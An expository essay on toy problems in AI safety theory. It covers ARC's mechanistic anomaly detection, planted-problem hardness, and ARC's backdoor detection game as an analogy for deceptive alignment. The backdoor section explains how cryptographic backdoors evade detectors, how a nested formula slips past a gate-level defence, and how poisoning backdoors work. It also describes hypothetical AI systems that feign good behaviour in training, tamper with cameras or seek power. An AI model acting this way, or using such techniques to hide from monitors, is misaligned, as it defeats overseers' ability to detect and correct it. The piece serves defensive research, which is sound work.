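Christiano used Fermat's test as an example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which discusses Carmichael numbers in general but doesn't work through 561. Primes and Carmichael numbers both pass the test, but by different mechanisms. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number n passes because it is a product of several distinct primes p for which p − 1 happens to divide n − 1.

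This does little harm until someone starts searching. Suppose you search for a large prime with a property that is rare among primes and common among composites, and you check primality with Fermat's test. You may well find a Carmichael number, which is composite but passes the test. Christiano compared this to an AI system that searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good and finds one that tampers with the cameras.

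The question in the post is whether an efficient algorithm can always identify which of two clearly different mechanisms produced an output. Mechanistic anomaly detection depends on such an algorithm existing, at least for sensor tampering. If none exists, training can't produce an honest reporter, however well it rewards honesty, and studying the network's internals won't help either.

Christiano knew of no counterexample. Primes and Carmichael numbers came closest, but good tests can tell them apart. He still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence because nobody can yet define "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough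 to search for one properly. A circuit can also show that hidden structure exists without showing what it is. For example, a number that fails Fermat's test must have smaller factors, but the test does not find them.

Christiano also doubted that anyone could find the distinguishing algorithm automatically, even where one exists. People had Fermat's test for centuries before they had a fast test without false positives. A general method for turning the weak test into a strong one would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, a result that mathematicians found only in the 1970s.

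The designer of a toy problem may claim that telling two cases apart requires real understanding, because they look identical to every obvious test. The worry is that someone will then find a fast algorithm that distinguishes them, as the Rabin–Miller test does for prime and composite numbers. Theoretical computer scientists have seen this happen repeatedly in problems with a planted answer, which is a solution the designer hides in the problem for the solver to find.

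### Planted equations

To plant an answer in a system of equations, choose $n$ secret bits, add up small random groups of them modulo 2 (so that $1 + 1 = 0$), and publish the groups with their sums. With four bits the result might be

$$\begin{aligned} x_1 + x_2 + x_3 &= 1, & x_1 + x_2 + x_4 &= 0,\\ x_2 + x_3 + x_4 &= 1, & x_1 + x_3 + x_4 &= 0. \end{aligned}$$

Adding the first two equations cancels $x_1$ and $x_2$ and leaves $x_3 + x_4 = 1$. The third equation then gives $x_2 = 0$ and the fourth gives $x_1 = 1$. Putting these values into the first equation gives $x_3 = 0$, so $x_4 = 1$ and the secret is $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. This method is Gaussian elimination, and a computer can do it with thousands of variables.

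Yet several very broad families of algorithms fail on the problem, including three mentioned in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021). Statistical query algorithms access the data only through estimated averages. The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger optimisation problems over positive semidefinite matrices. Low-degree polynomials compute a number by multiplying a few entries of the input at a time and adding up the products. For many other problems, the best known fast algorithm belongs to one of these families.

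Suppose a solver has to tell a planted system from one whose right-hand sides are coin flips. The planted system's right-hand sides also look like independent coin flips, unless the solver finds a set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel. The right-hand sides in such a set must add up to 0 if there is a planted answer, and otherwise do so only half the time. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set an even cover. If the smallest even cover contains more than $T$ equations, a test that combines at most $T$ equations at a time gets exactly the same statistics from both systems, so it can't tell them apart. In large random systems that don't have too many equations, the smallest even cover is huge. Elimination finds huge even covers without searching for them, because the equations are exactly linear and it can keep adding them together.

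A little noise ruins this. Suppose the designer publishes 0 instead of 1 for the first equation above. Elimination now returns $(0, 1, 1, 1)$, which satisfies all four published equations and is wrong in three of the four bits. In a larger system, if each published value is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $t$ equations is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^t.$$

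At an error rate of 1%, the sum of ten equations is right 91% of the time, the sum of a hundred 57% of the time, and the sum of a thousand about 50% of the time.

The noisy problem, learning parity with noise, is a standard hardness assumption in cryptography. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026), the best known algorithms for its usual form take time $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$, where $n$ is the number of variables, unless the error rate shrinks as the system grows. The version with only $k$ variables in each equation becomes easy again at around $n^{k/2}$ equations. With that many, some equations contain the same variables, and a solver can compare their values. For a thousand variables, three to an equation, the threshold is about 32,000 equations, so a designer who supplies too much data can make the planted answer easy to find.

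### Clustering with one point to spare

Theorists used to treat elimination as an isolated exception. It was the only fast method Zadik and colleagues knew of that succeeded where sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomials provably failed, until they found another for a problem that doesn't look like a system of equations.

The data are two groups of points in $d$ dimensions. Along one hidden direction, a point's coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, depending on its group. In every perpendicular direction, its coordinate is Gaussian noise. The solver has to recover the groups and the direction. The best earlier fast algorithms needed about $d^2$ points, and lower bounds for low-degree polynomials suggested that no fast algorithm could succeed with fewer. The algorithm of Zadik and colleagues needs only $d + 1$, which is 101 points instead of roughly 10,000 when $d$ is 100. With $d - 1$ points,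 no method, however slow, can reliably recover the direction.

A case small enough to do by hand shows the trick. Take three points in the plane:

$$z_1 = (0.2,\, 1.1), \qquad z_2 = (-1.4,\, -0.2), \qquad z_3 = (-1.0,\, 2.0).$$

Three vectors in a plane always satisfy some linear relation, and here it is $2z_1 + z_2 - z_3 = 0$. The same relation must hold for the points' coordinates along the hidden direction, which are their labels $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, so $2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 0$. Since each label is $+1$ or $-1$, the only solutions are $(1, -1, 1)$ and its negative, which describes the same grouping. Solving two linear equations with these labels then gives the direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$.

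In 100 dimensions there are $2^{101}$ possible sign patterns, far too many to try. So Zadik and colleagues translate the relation into a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some chosen vectors, and arrange it so that the correct labels correspond to an unusually short vector. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL), published in 1982, finds short vectors in a lattice. Its result is only guaranteed to be within an exponentially large factor of the shortest vector, but the wrong answers in this lattice are longer than that, so LLL still finds the correct labels.

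The attack depends on the labels being exact. If the coordinates along the hidden direction are only close to $+1$ and $-1$, the correct pattern gives a sum that is only close to zero, and by chance so do a great many of the other $2^{101}$ patterns. Zadik and colleagues expect the algorithm to fail even when the noise in the labels is as small as one over a power of $d$. The lower bounds for sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomials remain correct, but the attack showed that they don't extend to all fast algorithms on this problem, which has random noise in every direction except the hidden one.

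### The low-degree conjecture

Theorists had an answer to such exceptions: elimination and lattice reduction are brittle, so a lower bound should still predict hardness for problems with enough noise. Samuel Hopkins made this precise in a 2018 thesis. For a distribution $P$ of inputs with a planted answer and a null distribution $Q$ without one, the degree-$D$ advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P, Q) = \max_{f} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}},$$

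where $f$ ranges over polynomials of degree at most $D$ in the entries of the input. If the advantage is zero, every such polynomial has the same average with and without the planted answer.

The low-degree conjecture has three conditions. The null distribution must consist of independent coin flips, as in a random graph where each possible edge is present with probability one half. Relabelling the vertices must leave the planted distribution unchanged, so that a solver can't rely on special rows whose position is known. Each entry must also be replaced by a fresh coin flip with a small fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If the degree-$D$ advantage then stays bounded, the conjecture rules out reliable algorithms with running times up to about $n^D$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Dozens of papers have used the conjecture, or variants of it, as evidence that some problem in statistics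 or cryptography is hard.

In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) constructed a problem that meets all the conditions and has a much faster solution. They choose a random polynomial $p$ over a finite field with about $n$ elements and evaluate it at about $n/2$ random points. They write each pair $(\alpha, p(\alpha))$ in binary as a column of bits, which gives a table with about $2\log_2 n$ rows. Then they hide the table in an $n \times n$ symmetric matrix of coin flips and shuffle the labels. If $p$ has $m$ random coefficients, any $m - 1$ of its values are independent and uniform, so the advantage is exactly zero up to degree $m - 1$, and $m$ can be nearly as large as $n$.

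To find the polynomial, the solver guesses which rows contain the table, reads off the pairs, and runs a list-decoding algorithm from the theory of error-correcting codes. This algorithm returns every polynomial of suitable degree that passes through enough of the points, even if most of the points are wrong. Many pairs survive the noise because each has so few bits. With $n$ around 1,000, a pair has 20 bits, and if noise replaces 1% of the entries, 82% of the pairs are unchanged. Guessing the rows takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is more than polynomial but far less than the nearly exponential time the conjecture predicted.

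This left open whether the conjecture still held for polynomial-time algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) showed that it doesn't. Each vertex of Mao's graph has a hidden vector, and an algebraic rule applied to two vectors decides whether an edge joins their vertices. Small sets of edges again look perfectly random. The solver takes a piece of the matrix with on the order of $\log n$ rows and $\sqrt{n}$ columns, adds rows by multiplying existing ones entry by entry, and computes the rank of the result. The columns are almost certainly independent in a random graph, but in the planted graph the rule confines them to a space of smaller dimension, so the rank is lower.

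The test computes the rank by Gaussian elimination, which the noise condition was meant to prevent from working. Elimination still works when the noise rate is fixed and small enough, because the original columns are so short that many contain no altered entry, and the linear dependence among those columns is enough to lower the rank. The whole test runs in time proportional to the size of the input. Mao developed the final construction over several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6 and then used GPT 6 to speed up the test, so a designer should expect solvers to have the same help.

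These two graph problems exist only to refute the conjecture, but designers also have reason to doubt that more natural problems are safe. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies the problem of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains an unusual share of the data. The low-degree method wrongly predicts that a special case of this problem is hard, even with polynomials whose degree is a power of the dimension. The paper gives a simple polynomial-time algorithm that solves this case, including noisy variants. The algorithm relies on anti-concentration, roughly the fact that well-spread random points rarely cluster in a thin region. The problem lies outside Hopkins's conditions because the coordinates of its null distribution aren't independent, but many researchers had applied the low-degree method outside those conditions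 too.

A low-degree lower bound still rules out low-degree polynomials, and sometimes it implies more. Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, hide a copy of a fixed graph in a random graph whose average degree is at most one. They prove that if the advantage of polynomials vanishes at a polynomial degree that grows faster than $\log n$, then after any fixed amount of noise no test can detect the hidden graph, however long it runs. Above an average degree of one, they prove the same for hidden graphs that are sufficiently tree-like, and show that some such restriction is necessary. These results are of limited use to a puzzle designer, because a puzzle needs an answer that somebody could find, and the noise has removed it.

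According to Buhai and colleagues, more than two decades of failed attempts at planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph, may be as strong as any evidence that it is hard. They advise significant caution about claims of hardness based on low-degree bounds alone when a problem is new and little explored, because it has no such record. Nearly all toy problems are new and little explored, so this caution applies to them.

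### What to check in a draft problem

The designer can begin by listing every exact relation that always holds when the planted answer is present and otherwise holds only by chance. It may be an equation modulo 2, a label that is exactly a whole number, a direction with no variance, or a matrix of lower rank than it should have. Each suggests an algorithm to try, such as elimination, lattice reduction, a decoder, or a rank computation after multiplying rows together. Cryptographers have used the last of these to attack certain variants of the McEliece encryption system, where products of codewords fill an unusually small space. Mao suggests that a repaired low-degree conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that stays easy to detect after noise, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this, so for now designers have to look for such structure case by case.

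Noise prevents the shortcut only if it disturbs the exact relation. The noise in the clustering problem doesn't, and neither does the noise in the usual form of planted clique, where every edge inside the clique is present. Zadik and colleagues point out that rerandomising even a small constant fraction of the edges would destroy the clique. Hopkins's conjecture could therefore have supported only the hardness of a different problem, finding a group of vertices with unusually many edges between them.

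A problem can also be easy because its error rate is too low. Any system of $M$ equations in $N$ unknowns contains even covers of at most $N + 1$ equations, so Błasiok and colleagues conclude that an error rate below about $\log(M/N)/N$ is trivially small. With 1,000 unknowns and 10,000 equations, that is roughly 0.2%. Rates somewhat above this can still be too low. Mao's paper on noisy equations cites an algorithm for systems with five variables per equation and an error rate of $n^{-0.7}$, or 0.8% when $n$ is 1,000. The algorithm needs about $n^{1.8}$ equations and $e^{n^{0.1}}$ time, which is better than low-degree bounds would suggest, though low-degree predictions are usually meant for error rates that stay fixed as the problem grows.

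Heavy noise doesn't make every system hard either. Theorists had conjectured that noisy equations are hard whenever the system is a good expander, meaning that any small set of equations involves many different variables. Expansion rules out small even covers and so guarantees the low-degree lower bound. Błasiok and colleagues constructed systems with nearly the best possible expansion and solved them with a third of the values wrong, in time polynomial in the number of equations. The variables in each of their equations form a regular algebraic pattern, which turns the problem into decoding a well-known error-correcting code. Random systems have no such pattern, so the result doesn't weaken the evidence that they are hard. But a designer who builds instances by hand or from a convenient formula can't rely on that evidence.

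Worst-case hardness doesn't imply that random instances are hard either. Subset sum, finding which numbers in a list add up to a given target, is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P equals NP. Yet the lattice reduction algorithm LLL solves typical instances in polynomial time when the numbers come from certain random distributions. Evidence that a problem is hard therefore has to concern the distribution its instance generator draws from.

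A reduction is much stronger evidence that a problem is hard than a lower bound for a restricted family of algorithms. It is a proof that any fast solution to the new problem would yield a fast solution to an older one that many people have failed to solve. For example, an efficient solution to a noisy version of the clustering problem would break the standard assumption that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. Hardness results for backdoor detection similarly rest on cryptographic assumptions. But reductions between random problems are difficult to construct, because they have to turn one specific distribution of instances into another. Buhai and colleagues give the example of showing that random logical formulas have no solution. Nobody knows how to reduce the version with four variables per clause to the version with three, even when the formulas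 have similar numbers of clauses.

The older problem can also turn out to be easier than people thought. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes an attack on lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers had expected to withstand even quantum computers. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack, and experts told NPR that it poses no immediate risk and may never be practical. A designer who relies on a reduction should therefore state exactly which assumption it uses, and for which problem sizes, so that others can check whether a new attack affects it.

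## The backdoor detection game, and how relearning the function wins it

One of ARC's toy problems is a backdoor detection game with exact rules, and ARC has proved who wins it. ARC uses the game to study deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system notices when it is in training, behaves well until training ends, and then misbehaves. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats such a system as a backdoored model whose trigger is whatever indicates that training is over. Nobody plants this backdoor on purpose, so the training process corresponds to the attacker.

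In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give certain models a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights. A defender therefore can't always rely on inspecting a model once, before anyone uses it, though that would be ideal. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets the defender the easier task of deciding, while the model is running, whether a single input is the trigger.

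### The rules

The game uses a class of functions that read $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, and may disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
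4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender must work out which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw more random inputs from $D$, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$, and this order matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, they could pick an $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess. But because the attacker must choose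 $f$ first, $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on $x^*$. Then $f^*$ has to output 1 there, and the defender wins by rejecting any input that gets a 1.

### Relearning and voting

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are numbers and each function outputs 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. An interval can contain both 3 and 7, only 3, only 7, or neither, so all four labellings are possible. But any interval that contains the smallest and largest of three numbers also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

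Let $d$ be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

and no better, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender is therefore almost sure to win if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The attacker's best strategy shows why the defender can't do better. The attacker finds $d$ inputs for which the class contains every possible labelling, spreads probability over them, and chooses $f$ to label them at random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of $x^*$ and leaves the others unchanged. The result is another random labelling, so nothing about it reveals the backdoor.

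The defender's strategy is easiest to follow with numbers. Let $d$ be 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ be one in a million.

The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them by running the suspect function. If the function has a backdoor, some of these labels might be wrong, but the chance that the batch contains any wrong labels is at most 200,000 in a million, or 20%. The defender then uses the batch to predict what the original function would output on the input in question. If all the labels are correct, a classical prediction method is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time.

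A single spoiled batch could still mislead the defender, so the defender repeats the procedure with many fresh batches and takes a majority vote. At most about a fifth of the batches are spoiled, which is too few to form a majority. If the majority vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender rejects the input. This strategy wins at least 98.5% of the time, and no strategy can guarantee more than about 99.95%.

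The defender uses the suspect function only as a source of labels and never reads its description, although the rules supply it in full. The intended solution was to notice that the function computes its answer on the trigger in an unusual way, but this strategy would work just as well if the defender could see only the function's outputs. The shortcut is legitimate, because it breaks no rule and exploits no careless wording. ARC found it in its own problem and published it as the proof of its first main theorem.

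The classical prediction method takes exponential time, but any fast learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples from any distribution and produce a function that is very likely to be nearly right. Running that algorithm on each batch gives a polynomial-time defence, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in $n$ and in the acceptable failure rate. So every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

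### Obfuscated circuits and deep leaves

Relearning fails when the class of functions is too expressive to learn. Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the functions are polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist.

One tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The key's owner can "puncture" it at one input, producing a new key that computes the output for every other input. To someone who holds only the punctured key, the missing output still looks random. The other tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, which scrambles a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour was the original.

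The attacker takes $f$ to be an obfuscated pseudorandom function. For $f^*$, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$, writes the wrong answer for $x^*$ into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. The defender can't distinguish $f$ from $f^*$, which differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs. To see why, imagine a third circuit that has the punctured key but the right answer written in. It behaves exactly like $f$, so the obfuscator hides the difference between those two. It differs from $f^*$ only in the written-in bit, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which value of that bit is right.

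Decision trees allow a different kind of defence. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the given input and reject the input if its leaf is too deep.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the functions may disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion. The defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits. Fewer than one random input in 100,000 reaches any particular leaf that deep, so at most 1% reach any such leaf in the original tree, and false alarms are rare. If the trigger's leaf were shallow (16 bits or fewer) in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two paths would check at most 32 bits between them. At least one input in $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, would then follow both paths,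 and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs, more than the rules allow. The trigger is probably shallow in the original tree, and if so, it must be deep in the backdoored one.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the given function's structure in this way. Their tree defence needs no random examples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm could be. It also catches a branch of the computation that almost no ordinary input reaches, which is what the analogy implies a defence should catch.

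The idea is hard to extend even to formulas built from ANDs and ORs. The natural defence would look at the values entering each gate and reject the input if some gate received a combination that is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that gets past it. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula does the same, except that it also outputs 1 when every bit but the last is 1. A straightforward version would contain an AND of $n - 1$ bits, which almost never outputs 1 and so gives the backdoor away. Read nested the operations instead. With four bits, the formula is

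$$\bigl((x_1 \lor x_4 x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4 x_3\bigr)\,x_3,$$

where writing two terms side by side means AND. However long the formula, every gate receives every combination of values on at least one random input in eight. A defender might do better by rewriting the formula first, but then has to know which rewriting will expose the backdoor.

### Why ARC wants defences cheaper than learning

The theorem about VC dimension at first looks like good news about deceptive alignment. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a deceptive model that misbehaved on many more than one in $d$ inputs would misbehave often enough during training for training to correct it. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small $\varepsilon$, and the defender wins when $\varepsilon$ is small.

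ARC concluded that the winning strategy probably wouldn't carry over to deceptive models, writing that it "appears to be exploiting the flaw in our analogy". Relearning works because a randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to appear in random batches, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. The defender also trains new models by much the same process that produced the deceptive one, so they may be deceptive too.

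This is why ARC is interested in defences that need less computation than learning the function. Such a defence can't work by relearning the function, so the defender must recognise the trigger some other way. Christiano and colleagues consider it a central challenge to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

Christiano and colleagues found an artificial class of functions that is defendable but not efficiently learnable. Each function's outputs are independent coin flips, so nobody can learn it efficiently. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal backdoor and the defender wins by always accepting. Christiano and colleagues then gave each function one special input with its own assigned output. This makes backdoors possible, but the defender can read the special input from the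 function's description. Both versions satisfy the formal requirement, but we learn little from them about detecting mechanisms. A more natural candidate is the class of circuits with only logarithmic depth. It isn't efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, and ARC left open whether it is defendable.

Limiting the resources a defence can use may also allow new shortcuts. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also want a defence to use fewer resources than learning from scratch, but their defence never looks inside the model. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

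In *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain the trick with polynomials over a finite field. Suppose the correct answers come from a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables, and the model is wrong on at most one input in nine. To find the correct answer at $x^*$, the defender draws a random line through $x^*$ and runs the model on three other points of the line. Each point taken alone is a uniformly random input, so all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Along the line, the polynomial is a quadratic in one variable, so three correct values determine it, including its value at $x^*$. The defender repeats this with new lines and takes the most common result. This avoids learning the whole polynomial, which would mean finding about 5,000 coefficients.

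The attacker in this setting can choose $x^*$ freely, which is closer to a model that chooses when to misbehave. But Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial, and that the attacker has no control over them. Nobody knows of such a structure for a language model, and Alam and Saalmann leave open the question of whether natural language has anything like it. Still, the example shows that a defence can take little compute without using the mechanism, so setting a time limit isn't enough to ensure that defences are mechanistic.

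### Changing the rules

The random trigger is the weakest part of the analogy, but not the only doubtful part. The attacker in the game has unlimited time, while training has a finite budget. And the defender sees only the finished function, while an AI developer can watch the whole of training. ARC suggested four changes to the game:

- The original function must be the result of learning from a dataset.
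- The attacker may choose the trigger, provided it satisfies some formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see a record of the attacker's computation.

The budget would have to be quite tight to change the result about circuits, because the attacker there needs only polynomial time. Seeing the attacker's computation would help the defender much more, because it would reveal the original, unpunctured key. The defender could then use that key to compute the right answer for $x^*$ and compare it with the circuit's output.

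The first change is close to data poisoning, in which the attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with training examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a different form of relearning works there too. Kaneko's defender tries to reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker installs this rule only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then the attacker's training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a copy. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

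Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the key would have required solving a standard hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. This is consistent with ARC's result about circuits, because ARC's attacker writes the function directly instead of having to train it.

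However, Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko treats how to obtain them as a separate question. For deceptive alignment it is the main question, because a developer who already had thousands of examples of a model betraying them would know something was wrong without a theorem.

### Anomaly detection without an original function

All these versions of the game have an original function $f$, so an output is abnormal if it differs from what $f$ would have given. Mechanistic anomaly detection usually has no such function to compare against, only a set of trusted cases. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who questioned ARC's plans for handling empirical facts, also doubted that this kind of detection could work.

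ARC often assumed a simpler problem, which it called safe distillation. In this problem, a slow model is trustworthy, and a fast model has learned to give the same answers but may be deceptive. The detector must flag the inputs on which the fast model gives a different answer from the slow one, in about the time the fast model takes to run. The slow model serves as $f$, so what counts as an anomaly is clear. Matolcsi objected that nobody could say how the detector should use the slow model without running it. The rough idea was to match parts of one model's computation with parts of the other's. But if the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation and the fast one is a strong neural network, they will often choose the same move, and Matolcsi couldn't imagine finding anything in the network's activations that corresponds to branches of the search.

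Without a trusted model, the detector has to identify which new reasons are harmless. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, for instance whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill to the diamond vault. Others at ARC thought only stranger events would trigger a false alarm, but one of them, replying to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), counted false alarms among the most serious objections.

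ARC hoped to recognise camera tampering by its fragility. If an AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, it may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still show the same thing. A detector could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures conflict. Matolcsi pointed out a problem that ARC had no solution to. If the robber also tampers with the cameras, an honest defence includes protecting them, and deleting half of that defence would leave half the cameras unprotected. The pictures would then conflict, and the detector would flag an honest AI.

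Matolcsi's objection about deceptive alignment is more fundamental. A model that wants power behaves well in training and later turns on its developers because both serve its goal, so in a sense it acts for its usual reason both times. Xu's answer about the model that checks the date would also apply here, since the power-seeking model's conclusion that it is still in training will one day change. But the explanation must be detailed enough to include that conclusion, and the more detailed it is, the more often something harmless will make it fail.

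ARC's current plan doesn't depend on settling this. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), written on returning as ARC's executive director, Christiano proposes to explain why a model does well in training and use the explanation to predict when it will stop doing well, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Undetectable backdoors can defeat this kind of judgement about a whole model when the defender has only the finished weights. ARC therefore intends to monitor training and record structure as it enters the weights, before anything can obscure it. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

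## Running simple baselines on anomaly detection and reasoning benchmarks

ARC needed a proof to show that a defender can win its backdoor game by relearning the function, but designers of other problems can often find a shortcut in an afternoon by running a baseline, a deliberately simple method that shows how much of the problem is easy. Researchers in ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual data rather than unusual reasons for a model's output, went for years without running baselines properly.

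### Solving a benchmark with one line of code

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the load on a server every minute. An anomaly detector has to mark where in the series something went wrong. By 2020 the major data-mining conferences were regularly publishing papers on new detectors, many of them deep neural networks. Most of the papers compared detectors on a few public datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research group that had recorded server data.

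Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, asked how many of these problems were trivial. They counted a problem as trivial if one line of standard MATLAB code could solve it, using only basic operations such as means, standard deviations and differences between neighbouring values. The simplest line they used flags every time $t$ at which the measurement $x$ jumps by more than a fixed amount $b$:

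$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > b.$$

A slightly longer one computes the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a window of $k$ points around each point, and flags the point if its own jump exceeds the mean plus $c$ standard deviations plus $b$.

Wu and Keogh searched by brute force for values of $k$, $c$ and $b$ that would solve each of the 367 series in the Yahoo benchmark. They solved 316 of them, or 86.1%. For 193 series, more than half, they needed only $b$.

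They used the correct answers to choose these numbers separately for each series. Nobody could deploy such a detector, so it would be unfair to compare its 86.1% with the score of one that had to set its own threshold. The figure is better read as a measure of how easy the benchmark is. In most of the series, the size of a single jump distinguishes the anomaly from everything else, so a network that finds it need not have learned anything subtler. The share was 65.7% for the series from real systems and about 91% for the synthetic ones, so the planted anomalies were easier to find.

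Keogh, who has worked with mosquito data, offered an analogy. Suppose a paper reports that deep learning can tell two species of mosquito apart in photographs with 97.8% accuracy, and someone then does it with 100% accuracy in one line of code. Readers would suspect a trick, perhaps that the photographs of one species were JPEG files and those of the other were GIFs. The original paper might still be sound, but readers would want to see its method succeed again with all the files in the same format.

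### Labels that no good detector would match

Wu and Keogh found four flaws, including triviality and too high a density of anomalies. In some of the NASA series, more than half of the test data is one continuous anomaly, though the usual premise of anomaly detection is that anomalies are rare.

The labels were also wrong in places. Numenta's data on New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found several of these and none of the official five would score zero. Even the marathon label was doubtful, since Wu and Keogh attribute that anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day.

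The fourth flaw was that the last anomaly in a Yahoo series tends to come near the end, because many real systems run until they fail and the recording stops there. A detector that ignores the data and flags the final point therefore has an excellent chance of being right.

Together, these flaws make it hard to learn anything from a score. A perfect score on mislabelled data suggests an error somewhere. Wu and Keogh thought decades-old methods could probably match a score of 0.9, and they recommended abandoning all four datasets.

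Their replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, has exactly one anomaly in each test series. The detector gives the most likely location and is either right or wrong. To get subtle anomalies with trustworthy labels, they used evidence that the detector doesn't see. One series is a pressure recording of a patient's pulse, and they labelled its anomaly from an electrocardiogram made at the same time, which clearly shows the abnormal heartbeat. For another, they replaced one right footstep with a left one in a recording of a person with an uneven gait. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the swapped step by looking carefully, so it was neither trivial nor impossible to find. They kept a few problems that one line of code might solve, because they wanted a range of difficulty and because some real faults are that simple.

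### How random guessing scored 0.77

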